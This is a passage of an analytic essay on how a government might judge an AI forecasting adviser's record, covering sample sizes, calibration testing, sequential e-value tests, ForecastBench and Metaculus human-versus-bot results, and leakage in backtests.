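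*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compares five ways of organising copies of one Claude model into a forecasting team. Each team forecast the same 100 market questions, and the average Brier scores ranged from 0.153 to 0.181. On a standard paired test, no two teams differed significantly. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimated that separating the worst team from the other four would take between about 390 and 480 questions, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Most of the remaining pairs would need between 1,100 and 2,500, and two teams had such similar scores that a million questions would not separate them. The whole run took a little over three hours and cost about $110, so the main obstacle to a larger test is the shortage of settled questions for grading the forecasts.

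### Fifty questions about one crisis

Asking more questions about each crisis adds less evidence than asking the same number about unrelated events, because the answers share causes. During a standoff over the island, an examiner could ask fifty questions, such as whether insurers will withdraw cover, whether airlines will suspend flights, and whether the navy will fire on a ship. If the president of the threatening state backs down, most of the answers will be "no".

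Grimmer and colleagues give a formula that shows how much this matters. Suppose a forecaster answers N questions in each of T elections. Any two results from the same election have a correlation of ρ (zero if they are unrelated, one if they always move together), and results from different elections have none. If σ² is the variance of a single result, the variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is

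σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T.

Asking more questions shrinks the first term but not the second, which falls only with more elections. So N questions about one crisis give as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent questions, where ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.2, 50 questions are equivalent to 50/10.8, or about 4.6, independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than five.

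Correlation between outcomes can make the counting test unreliable. Suppose the 100 forecasts of 2% came from two crises, with 50 questions about each and a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes within each crisis. The expected number of hits is still two, but the standard deviation rises from 1.4 to 4.6. Six hits would no longer be surprising, and an examiner who treated the forecasts as independent would wrongly judge many good advisers to be poorly calibrated.

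Grimmer and colleagues checked how much state results help in practice. They took FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth, simulated up to 1,000 elections from it, and counted how many it took to show that a forecaster who knew that model was better than real competitors. Against *The Economist*'s forecast, this took 302 elections when they scored the national count of electoral votes by squared error, and 21 when they scored the probabilities for each state. Even 21 presidential elections still take 84 years. They also warn that a forecaster can do better on the average state and worse on the national result, because a few swing states decide it. Likewise, an adviser could do well on forty-nine side questions about a crisis and badly on the question of the blockade.

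The examiner also needs to know the correlation, and a handful of crises is too few to estimate it. Developers who test language models on groups of related questions have a standard correction for this, but *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that it understates the uncertainty when there are few groups. If a category contains only one source of questions, the sample can't show how much sources differ. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that the usual error bars are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions. Of the methods it tested on grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave accurate ranges at every sample size. Anyone reading an adviser's record should therefore check how many separate crises it covers before looking at the number of questions.

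### Calibration across all probabilities

The usual summary of calibration across an adviser's many different probabilities is the binned calibration error, the average gap across bins that Turtel and colleagues measured. It comes out too high for a good forecaster. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfectly calibrated model, drew 200 forecasts at a time and sorted them into 15 bins. The measured error was consistently large even though the true error was zero. In a bin with 20 forecasts of 50% from a perfect forecaster, the expected number of events is ten, but the actual number will differ from that by 1.8 on average, a gap of about 9 percentage points. Every gap counts as positive, so gaps in opposite directions do not cancel out.

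An examiner therefore has to compare the measured error with what a perfect forecaster would score on the same number of questions. Roelofs and colleagues found that with fewer than 500 forecasts, a test reliably detects only errors above 10 percentage points. Detecting an error of 2 points takes more than 10,000 forecasts. Bins that hold equal numbers of forecasts work better than bins of equal width, particularly when most forecasts are near one end of the scale, as they would be for an adviser on rare events.

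A calibration test can miss small errors even with a very large sample. In simulations for *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025), a standard test detected the mildest miscalibration only about 60% of the time with 50,000 observations. But comparing two advisers can take far fewer. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) compared pairs of language models on multiple-choice questions, and in eight of nine settings, fewer than 200 questions on average were enough to tell which model was better calibrated. The comparison is easier when the two models differ widely in calibration, and exam questions are neither rare events nor linked to one another. Still, a ministry might learn that one adviser is worse calibrated than another long before it could certify either as well calibrated.

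A narrow test of calibration also needs less data than a general one. Suppose an adviser says 2% for events that happen 5% of the time. A binned calibration error on 500 forecasts would probably miss this gap of 3 percentage points, but counting how many events occur among 200 forecasts of 2% has a 79% chance of detecting it.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023) proved in *T-Cal* that no finite record can reveal every kind of miscalibration. Suppose events happen too often when an adviser forecasts 20.0%, too seldom when it forecasts 20.1%, too often again at 20.2%, and so on. These errors cancel within any bin of ordinary width. Narrower bins could separate them, but the errors might alternate at a still finer scale, and eventually there are too few forecasts to fill the bins. In the worst case, a test that wrongly flags 5% of perfectly calibrated forecasters will flag such an adviser no more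 than 5% of the time, which is no better than flagging forecasters at random.

The proof is less alarming for a real adviser, because 20.0% and 20.1% presumably come from much the same reasoning. If an examiner assumes that neighbouring probabilities have similar errors, testing is possible but slow. Under one common version of that assumption, halving the smallest detectable error takes about 5.7 times as many forecasts. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by measuring how far the forecasts would have to move to become calibrated. The strange adviser is almost calibrated on this measure, because merging 20.0% with 20.1% cancels the alternating errors. Halving the smallest detectable error then takes four times as many forecasts, and the paper shows that no test can improve on that rate. More simply, a ministry can make the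 adviser choose from a short list of probabilities, such as 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and count how many of the events given each probability happen.

### Checking the record as it grows

All these sample sizes assume that the examiner decides in advance when to stop. Officials are more likely to check the record after every crisis and call for an inquiry once it looks bad, which raises the false alarm rate of an ordinary test. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated a comparison of 600 forecasts using a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. When the examiner also ran the test after 150, 300 and 450 forecasts and stopped at any significant result, the false alarm rate was 12%.

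Waiting until the end of a test to check the results can hide errors that cancel out. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, imagine a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year. If the model's forecasts run too high for six months and too low for the next six, it may look well calibrated over the full year.

An e-value lets the examiner check the results at any time. It is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the claim under test is true. The likelihood ratio against the adviser meets this condition. If 2% is right, the ratio has a 2% chance of being 10 and a 98% chance of being 0.816, so its average is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. After each new event, the examiner multiplies the running total by the new ratio. The total is like the stake of a gambler who starts with one coin and keeps betting it against the adviser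 at the adviser's own odds. If the adviser's probabilities are right, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 coins is at most one in twenty. The examiner can therefore reject the 2% as soon as the total reaches 20, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%. Abraham Wald built a test on running likelihood ratios in the 1940s, but his version also set a lower boundary at which the examiner had to stop and accept the claim.

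In the running case, the first blockade alone brings the total to at most 10, which is not enough to stop, and about eleven quiet periods would cancel that increase. Two blockades in the first nine disputes would bring the total to 24, and the examiner could stop. The start date for the count must not be chosen because of the blockade, since starting with a disaster inflates the total tenfold in the rival's favor.

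Rejecting the 2% does not show that the rival's forecast is better. If the true risk were 10%, the test would eventually reject the adviser's 2%, even though that forecast would have a slightly better expected Brier score than the rival's 20%. The two forecasts tie on that score at a true risk of 11%, halfway between them. Henzi and Ziegel show that a test of whether the adviser scores at least as well as the rival should therefore use 11% in place of 2%. A blockade then multiplies the total by only 0.20/0.11, or 1.8, and a quiet period multiplies it by 0.80/0.89, or 0.90. Even if the rival is exactly right, the expected number of disputes needed to reach 20 to 1 rises from ten to about 87.

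That test also starts from the claim that the adviser is at least as good in every dispute, so rejecting that claim shows only that the adviser was worse in some of them. It is more useful to know which forecaster has been better on average. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) provides a method that gives a range for the difference between their average scores, and the range remains valid whenever the examiner decides to stop.

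E-values also help with the problem of the alarmist rival. An average of several e-values is itself an e-value, so the examiner can run separate totals against the adviser, using rival forecasts of 5%, 10% and 20%, and average them. If the true risk is 5%, the first total will grow while the one based on 20% shrinks. The drawback of this flexibility is lower power than an ordinary test with a fixed sample size. In Henzi and Ziegel's comparison of rain forecasts for four airports, which had thousands of days of data, the two approaches mostly agreed. The loss of power would matter more to a ministry with a dozen disputes.

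When forecasts overlap, a test can count the same event several times. Suppose the adviser issues a new 90-day forecast every week. A single blockade could then turn as many as thirteen forecasts into hits. If each hit has a ratio of about ten, multiplying them all would produce odds of ten trillion to one from one event. Henzi and Ziegel avoid this by splitting the forecasts into separate chains, so that no two in the same chain overlap, then multiplying the ratios within each chain and averaging the results. The blockade then counts for a factor of about ten. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) discusses further corrections that determine when an examiner may stop while some outcomes are still unknown, and finds that they can severely reduce a test's power.

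Repeated forecasts of the same event do contain some information about calibration. A well-calibrated forecaster's next revision should be unpredictable, because the current forecast should already reflect anything that could predict it. If an adviser's figure for the island regularly creeps from 2% to 3% to 5% once it has begun to rise, the adviser is reacting too slowly to news. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) offers a way to test the calibration of such sequences. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when a model's calibration changes, so it would not raise one for an adviser that had always given 2% when the true probability was 20%.

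A sequential test lets an examiner stop early if the evidence is strong, but it doesn't add events or make related ones independent. After ten disputes, the running likelihood ratio is the same as if the examiner had waited for all ten before calculating it. A government that faces two independent disputes of this kind a year would need about five years to detect an adviser that gives a probability of 2% when the true probability is 20%. It would need more than 36 years to detect one that gives 1% when the true probability is 5%, and the supplier would have replaced the model many times by then.

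## What forecasting tournaments show, and whether a record carries over

An adviser that faces two comparable disputes a year cannot build a useful record on disputes alone, so a government has to look at the adviser's other forecasts. Forecasting tournaments produce many of these. The organisers write questions that will have clear answers within weeks or months, such as whether a certain president will leave office by 30 June. They fix in advance the wording and sources that will decide each answer. Entrants give probabilities and can usually revise them until the question closes. Once a question is settled under those criteria, the organisers score every entrant by the same rule. Over dozens or hundreds of settled questions, luck starts to average out.

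### Tetlock's experts and the Good Judgment Project

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing political experts in the 1980s. According to Harford, Tetlock was struck that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would happen next. He collected forecasts for about twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 experts, who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, gave probabilities for roughly 28,000 possible outcomes. Most questions had three possible answers, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same.

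This format let Tetlock compare the experts with a forecaster who assigned each answer a one-third probability, and with simple rules that predicted no change or extended the recent trend. On average the experts barely beat the equal split, and they did worse than the simple rules. Specialists forecasting in their own fields did hardly better than well-read outsiders. Some of the worst errors were at the ends of the probability scale, where outcomes that the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the outcomes they called certain did not happen.

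IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services, later paid for a much larger test. Between 2011 and 2015, research teams competed to forecast about 500 questions on world affairs, most of which closed within a year. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different working conditions, to separate the effect of the conditions from the volunteers' talent. About an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning techniques, such as starting from a base rate, improved accuracy by roughly 10%. Working in teams that shared information improved it by about 23% in the first year.

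After each year the project put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. About 70% of them stayed in the top group the following year, whereas most would have fallen back to the average if they had just been lucky. This is good evidence that a record on geopolitical questions carries over to similar questions the next year.

Forecasters who revised often, in small steps, were also more accurate. Some of that advantage comes from timing, since forecasters have more news to draw on the day before a deadline than three months earlier. A government that must decide three months before the deadline whether to send a fleet should therefore ask how accurate an adviser's first forecasts are, because an average over the whole life of each question will overstate their accuracy.

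The project's forecasters were well calibrated overall. In a 2017 analysis of three years of their forecasts, Don Moore and colleagues found that confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, but the gap was wider among the most confident forecasts. Events given a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, giving 95% to one answer means giving 5% to the other, so the answers given 5% turned out to be right about 15% of the time. Someone planning for a disaster that these forecasters gave a 5% chance would have underestimated the risk by a factor of three.

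### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which applies the tournament method to AI systems. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, followed closely by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

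The gap between Cassi and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as they were, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove that any of the systems is as accurate as the superforecasters, because a small real gap would often produce similar p-values. Cassi was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute considers this important because market questions often require judgement about novel, one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up figures and computing base rates, which suits a machine.

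Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, disputed the claim eight days later. It sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections deserve checking. In *Not So Fast*, the company argues that the human baseline comes from a single exercise in July 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time, and says the overlapping margins of error are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

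The extrapolation for market questions compares each forecaster with the market price. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated the results from the published data. On the 57 market questions that have settled since 2024, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market's. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on a different, later set. By the formula in *Foresight Arena*, it would take roughly 6,000 questions to confirm a difference of about 0.005, so the 57-question baseline is too small to show whether the system is better than the superforecasters, regardless of the baseline's age.

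The published index can also mislead readers who track it over time. It converts an average Brier score B into 100 × (1 − √B), so always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that the superforecasters led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions in April 2026. By August, the superforecasters were at 75.6 and Cassi was at 76.6, although the superforecasters had made no new forecasts. Dominus explains that ForecastBench adds each entrant's margin over the market to the market's average error across all settled questions, and that this average had risen.

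Good Judgment's second complaint is that existing data can settle some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup (sports databases) or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record (climate records). It contrasts these with the unfamiliar, data-poor problems that its clients bring. The more market questions there are that data can settle, the weaker a lead on market questions is as evidence of judgement about one-off events.

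The third complaint is that AI systems may copy market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market and explained that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A system that copies market prices will look like a good forecaster on any question that has an accurate market.

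Dominus calculated that copying the market price alone would score about 70.9 points on ForecastBench. Of 527 entries with enough settled questions to test, 442 scored significantly worse than the price they had been shown. Only Cassi and the superforecasters beat the price convincingly, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Neither result remains significant after correcting for 527 tests, but Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. So copying may explain a large part of the field's performance, but it can't explain Cassi's. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% looked about right.

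Weaker systems forecast much better when they are given the market price. FRI's own baseline models scored 68.1 on market questions with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. These models had no access to news, so a full forecasting system would lose less without the price. Still, a confidential question about one island may have no market price, and an adviser that had relied on prices would then lack its best source.

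A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* also objected that comparing one AI with the median of a crowd is unfair to the AI, because a crowd's median usually beats most of its members. This objection barely applies to Cassi's result, because Cassi's system combines several models. On the other side, a superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out that with enough attempts, some AI system will eventually beat the human score by chance.

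FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. Good Judgment argues that the results of another single round would also go out of date, and proposes a continuing contest in which both sides update their forecasts and real decision-makers choose the questions.

### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus, the public forecasting site, runs a tournament that avoids two of these problems. It pays ten professional forecasters, called "Pros", to answer some of the same questions as the AI systems during the same season, so the human baseline is always up to date. It also hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored 173 bots, 111 of them entered by outside developers, on 297 questions. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would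 file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. The Pros answered 99 of the 297. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, combined them into a team, and compared it with the team of Pros.

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores, so it can be converted into the likelihood ratios used earlier. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's research, gives p-values for the older seasons, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest. The ratios below are approximate because numeric questions use a different scale.

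| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | p-value | Typical likelihood ratio per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 0.036 | 1.12 to 1 for the Pros |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 0.079 | 1.09 to 1 for the Pros |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 0.001 | 1.19 to 1 for the Pros |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 0.00001 | 1.22 to 1 for the Pros |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 0.247 (one-sided) | 1.01 to 1 for the Pros |
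| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.935 | 1.003 to 1 for the Pros |

In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's finding that the Pros had won every season by a large margin. In the spring results, which Metaculus published in September, the Pros no longer had a clear lead. The 95% range for spring runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros may still have had a modest advantage, or the bots may have had a smaller one. The further change between spring and summer is too small to support a conclusion.

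Individually, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in spring, and four did in summer. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, so parity holds for the best systems but not for AI forecasters in general. The spring bot team did better than the Pro team on numeric questions (a score of 3.47) and worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51), the form a blockade question takes. With only 63 yes-or-no questions and 21 numeric ones, that pattern may be noise.

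AI systems also compete with people in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest. In spring 2026 a system from the company Preseen came third. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Cup for the first time. The Cup has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten, and luck plays a large part in who wins. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, cites a calculation that in a contest of that length a noticeably worse forecaster would beat a perfect one 24% of the time. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, likens these successes to exhibition results and says they don't establish that AI systems are the equals of human forecasters.

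Open contests also reward the gamble that Paleka and colleagues describe, in which an entrant picks one side of a big uncertainty and answers every related question to match. In a large field, some entrants will have bet heavily on each side, so a gambler will probably finish first. Finishing near the top several seasons in a row is better evidence of skill than winning once.

### From ordinary questions to a blockade

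Even a long and honest forecasting record covers only certain kinds of question. Paleka and colleagues note that forecasting sites favour subjects that interest competitive forecasters, and that benchmarks keep only the questions that resolve within the test period. Image-recognition benchmarks also had odd contents, such as many dog breeds, but the skills models learned from them proved useful elsewhere. Paleka and colleagues see little evidence so far that success on forecasting benchmarks carries over in the same way.

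Results by topic do not yet show a stable pattern. Lu tested 12 language models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. The best of them, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.120 on politics, 0.135 on economics and 0.189 on the environment. Li, Li and Zhou found better results on economics than on politics in their test on the 2026 Middle East war. But the two sets of questions differed greatly. Some of Lu's political questions were about American debates and approval ratings, while the answers to the war questions depended on the choices of several hostile governments. A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are, so these figures do not measure calibration by topic. An adviser's good score on "geopolitics" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions it covers.

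A model's forecasting record sometimes lacks the questions that matter most to the user. Lu found that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used through the company's own service, gave no answer to nine questions about relations between China and Taiwan, which Lu attributes to censorship. A ministry concerned about Taiwan might not notice this gap if it saw only an average score over several hundred questions.

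A minister often wants answers to conditional questions, such as how likely a blockade is if the fleet stays in port and how likely it is if the fleet sails. According to Alexander, FRI tested AI systems on such questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. A new benchmark should give a better measure within months.

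The ministry must also make sure that it is buying the system that earned the record. Tournament bots combine a language model with software that searches for news, runs several forecasts and merges them. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots beat plain versions of their models by 5 to 11 points per question. *AI forecasting in 2026* also cites a live test in which removing search made a system's Brier score 3.6 times as high. A government that installs the same language model on a secret network with no internet connection is therefore not using the forecaster that was tested, even if it has the same name. Classified reports might make up for some of the lost search results, but no public tournament can test that.

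### Low probabilities

The average score is least informative about low probabilities, such as the blockade forecast. Suppose a tournament has 250 questions on which the true chance is 50% and 250 on which it is 2%. Anna says 60% on all the 50% questions and is exactly right on the 2% questions. Ben is exactly right on the 50% questions but says 0.2% on the 2% questions, a tenth of the true chance. Anna's mistakes add an expected 2.5 to her total Brier score, and Ben's add only 0.08. Ben will probably finish well ahead, even though Anna is a much better person to ask about a blockade.

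Counting the rare events that happened would reveal Ben's error. His forecasts imply half an event among the 250 questions, but about five would occur. An examiner therefore needs separate results for low forecasts, and enough of them. The spring comparison on Metaculus counted only 63 yes-or-no questions. If a tenth of those had probabilities below 5%, a season would supply about six. Collecting the 184 cases needed, on average, to distinguish a stated 2% from a true 5% would then take around thirty seasons.

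ForecastBench has far more data. Dominus counts over 3,000 settled market questions across 33 rounds, about half with prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. That could support a serious test of low forecasts, although many of the questions share causes. But a market price is often low because the deadline is close and nothing has happened. A forecaster can do well on such questions just by noticing the date, which is little help in judging what a hostile fleet already at sea will do in the next 90 days.

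The same data suggest that skill in the middle of the probability scale does not necessarily extend to its ends. Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market when its price was near 50% and worst when it was near certainty. This is partly arithmetic, because a price of 2% on an event that doesn't happen already has an almost perfect Brier score, which leaves little room for improvement. The difference was much smaller among the 90 strongest entries, but it did not disappear.

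Developers also tune their systems for tournaments. In the autumn 2025 tournament, 38% of the winning bots capped their forecasts at a minimum and a maximum, and among winners, those that did so tended to score higher. This is probably because one extreme forecast on a misread question can cancel a season's gains, while an extreme forecast that comes true adds little to the score. Such limits make sense in a tournament, but if an adviser has a floor of 2%, its 2% for the blockade may mean only "2% or less", and it will give the same figure to a serious crisis and to a dispute that has been dormant for forty years.

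Another common adjustment, called Platt scaling, uses past results to correct a system's overconfidence or underconfidence. It turns each probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies them by one number, adds another, and turns the result back into a probability. The two numbers are those that best fit the settled questions. Metaculus's analysis found that this lowered bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average, a useful gain. But if the settled questions mostly had middling probabilities, the correction for rare events is an extrapolation. With a multiplier of 0.75 and nothing added, a forecast of 40% becomes 42% and a forecast of 2% becomes 5%. The first change would hardly matter, but the second raises the forecast above the 3.3% threshold for sending the fleet.

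### Longer horizons and unfamiliar subjects

Tournament questions usually close soon. In Lu's set, the average time between forecast and outcome was 38 days, and the spring Metaculus questions all settled between January and May. A 90-day forecast is not far outside that range. But decisions about building ships or moving factories off the island depend on the risk over years, and small differences in a short forecast become large over that time. If the chance of a blockade is 2% in every 90-day period and the periods are independent, it is about 33% over five years. If the chance is 0.5% per period, it is about 10%. It would be hard to distinguish these two rates using a season of short questions.

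Evidence on long-range forecasts is thin because researchers must wait so long for it. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) checked predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on subjects where expertise gave no short-run advantage. Nuclear proliferation and national borders both involve slow change and rare events, so even among rare geopolitical events, a record on one kind may not carry over to another.

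FRI organised the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 to connect short-term accuracy with views about distant catastrophes. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists discussed 172 questions on subjects including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of argument changed neither group's views much.

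When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. Superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. That rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Similarly, a system that always predicts peace can look as accurate as an expert over a few peaceful years.

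On AI progress, the superforecasters' records were a poor guide. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025, which favours the specialists by 3.7 to 1. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists gave them 24.6%. These four outcomes are not fully independent, because faster progress in AI would make all of them more likely. Even so, like the missed Millennium Prize forecast, they suggest that people chosen for accuracy in one field can all misjudge another in the same way.

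The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the long-run risks. Equally accurate forecasters held very different views, so a government could not settle the argument by adopting the view of the best short-term forecasters. Short-term skill may still be useful for judging long-run risks, since nobody yet knows who is right about them. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

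### What a good record justifies

A strong record in live tournaments is good evidence that a system can find relevant information, use base rates sensibly and rank likely events above unlikely ones. That is enough to justify preferring its forecast to that of an expert who has never tracked their accuracy, using it to monitor many disputes at once and flag those that deserve human attention, and taking its probabilities more or less at face value on questions like the ones it has answered. The record gives weaker support for relying on a 2% forecast of a blockade, and whether that support is enough depends on what is at stake in the decision.

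The minister in the running case should send the fleet if the chance of a blockade exceeds 3.3%. The adviser's estimate is 2% and the rival's is 20%, so the chance passes that threshold once the minister gives the rival's model more than about 7.4% credence. Suppose the adviser's tournament record would lower that credence to 3% if the record carried over fully to blockades, and would leave it at 20% if the record did not carry over at all. The minister should then keep the fleet in port only if he is at least 74% confident that the record carries over. Another season of good scores on elections and share prices would do little to raise that confidence.

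A more useful step is to ask the supplier for every forecast below 5% that the same version of the system made on geopolitical questions, at least two months before the deadline and without a market price to copy. If 200 such forecasts averaged 2% and four of the events happened, the adviser's 2% would deserve a good deal of trust. If twelve happened, the minister should read the 2% as closer to 6%, and the fleet should sail even if no rival has given a forecast.

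## Testing on past crises, similar cases and simulated worlds

Live tournaments supply few low-probability forecasts on strategic questions, so a ministry may want more test cases. It can ask the adviser to forecast crises that have already ended, pool the island dispute with many roughly similar ones, or test the adviser on a simulated world with computer-generated outcomes. These methods quickly yield hundreds or thousands of outcomes, but none of them is the blockade itself, and each method can make the adviser look better calibrated than it is, for a different reason.

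### Past crises

In a backtest, an AI adviser forecasts past events as if their outcomes were unknown. The examiner picks a date before the outcome, gives the adviser only documents from before that date, and scores the answer immediately. An adviser could work through every naval crisis since 1945 in a day. The danger is temporal leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the adviser.

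Sometimes the answer to a question can be inferred from how the question was chosen. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. The same problem arises when an examiner keeps only questions that have already been settled. For example, the question of whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can be settled early only if a war breaks out. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had this flaw, and at least 10% in another. Questions that developers write from news reports after the events are often worse, because reporters seldom cover things that did not happen. On one such set, even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

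A list of famous crises has a similar bias, because many are famous for having led to war or nearly done so. An adviser could look perceptive on such a list just by raising all its probabilities. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Searching the web creates more leaks. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 settled Metaculus questions and used Google's date filter to request only pages from before each question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41% at least one page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

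One question was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but included launches up to 2023. Another page, dated 2020, included Finland's entry into NATO in 2023. For a question about a US–Iran war by 2024, the filter let through a CNN timeline of the two countries' conflict up to 2025. The timeline listed no such war, which was enough to infer that the answer was no.

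El Lahib and colleagues then had a language model use these pages to forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer. With clean pages, its average Brier score was 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. With pages that contained strong or direct leaks, its score was 0.108. Leaks could therefore make a forecaster with almost no skill look excellent in a backtest.

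Developers can add more filters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four layers: the search engine's date filter, a language model that checks the results for later information, date limits on data tools, and a block on the websites that settle the questions. Filters still miss some later information. In *OracleProto* (2026), 1.37% of 10,000 audited search results contained a fact from after the cutoff despite having passed a filter. If such results were spread at random, an adviser that read 50 results per question would see at least one on about half its questions, although many would be irrelevant to the answer.

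These filters do not remove the effect of later events on search rankings, so an old page can rank highly because of what happened after it was written. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. Filtering can also make the adviser look better than it is by removing an updated page whose original version would have misled it. A better solution is a frozen collection of pages from the time, searched with a method that later events have not influenced.

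### What the model remembers

An adviser with no web access may still have learned the outcome in training. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, measured how much this helps. They further trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents about forecasting questions, but included the outcomes in only one copy's documents. One such document per question improved that copy's average Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents per question, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

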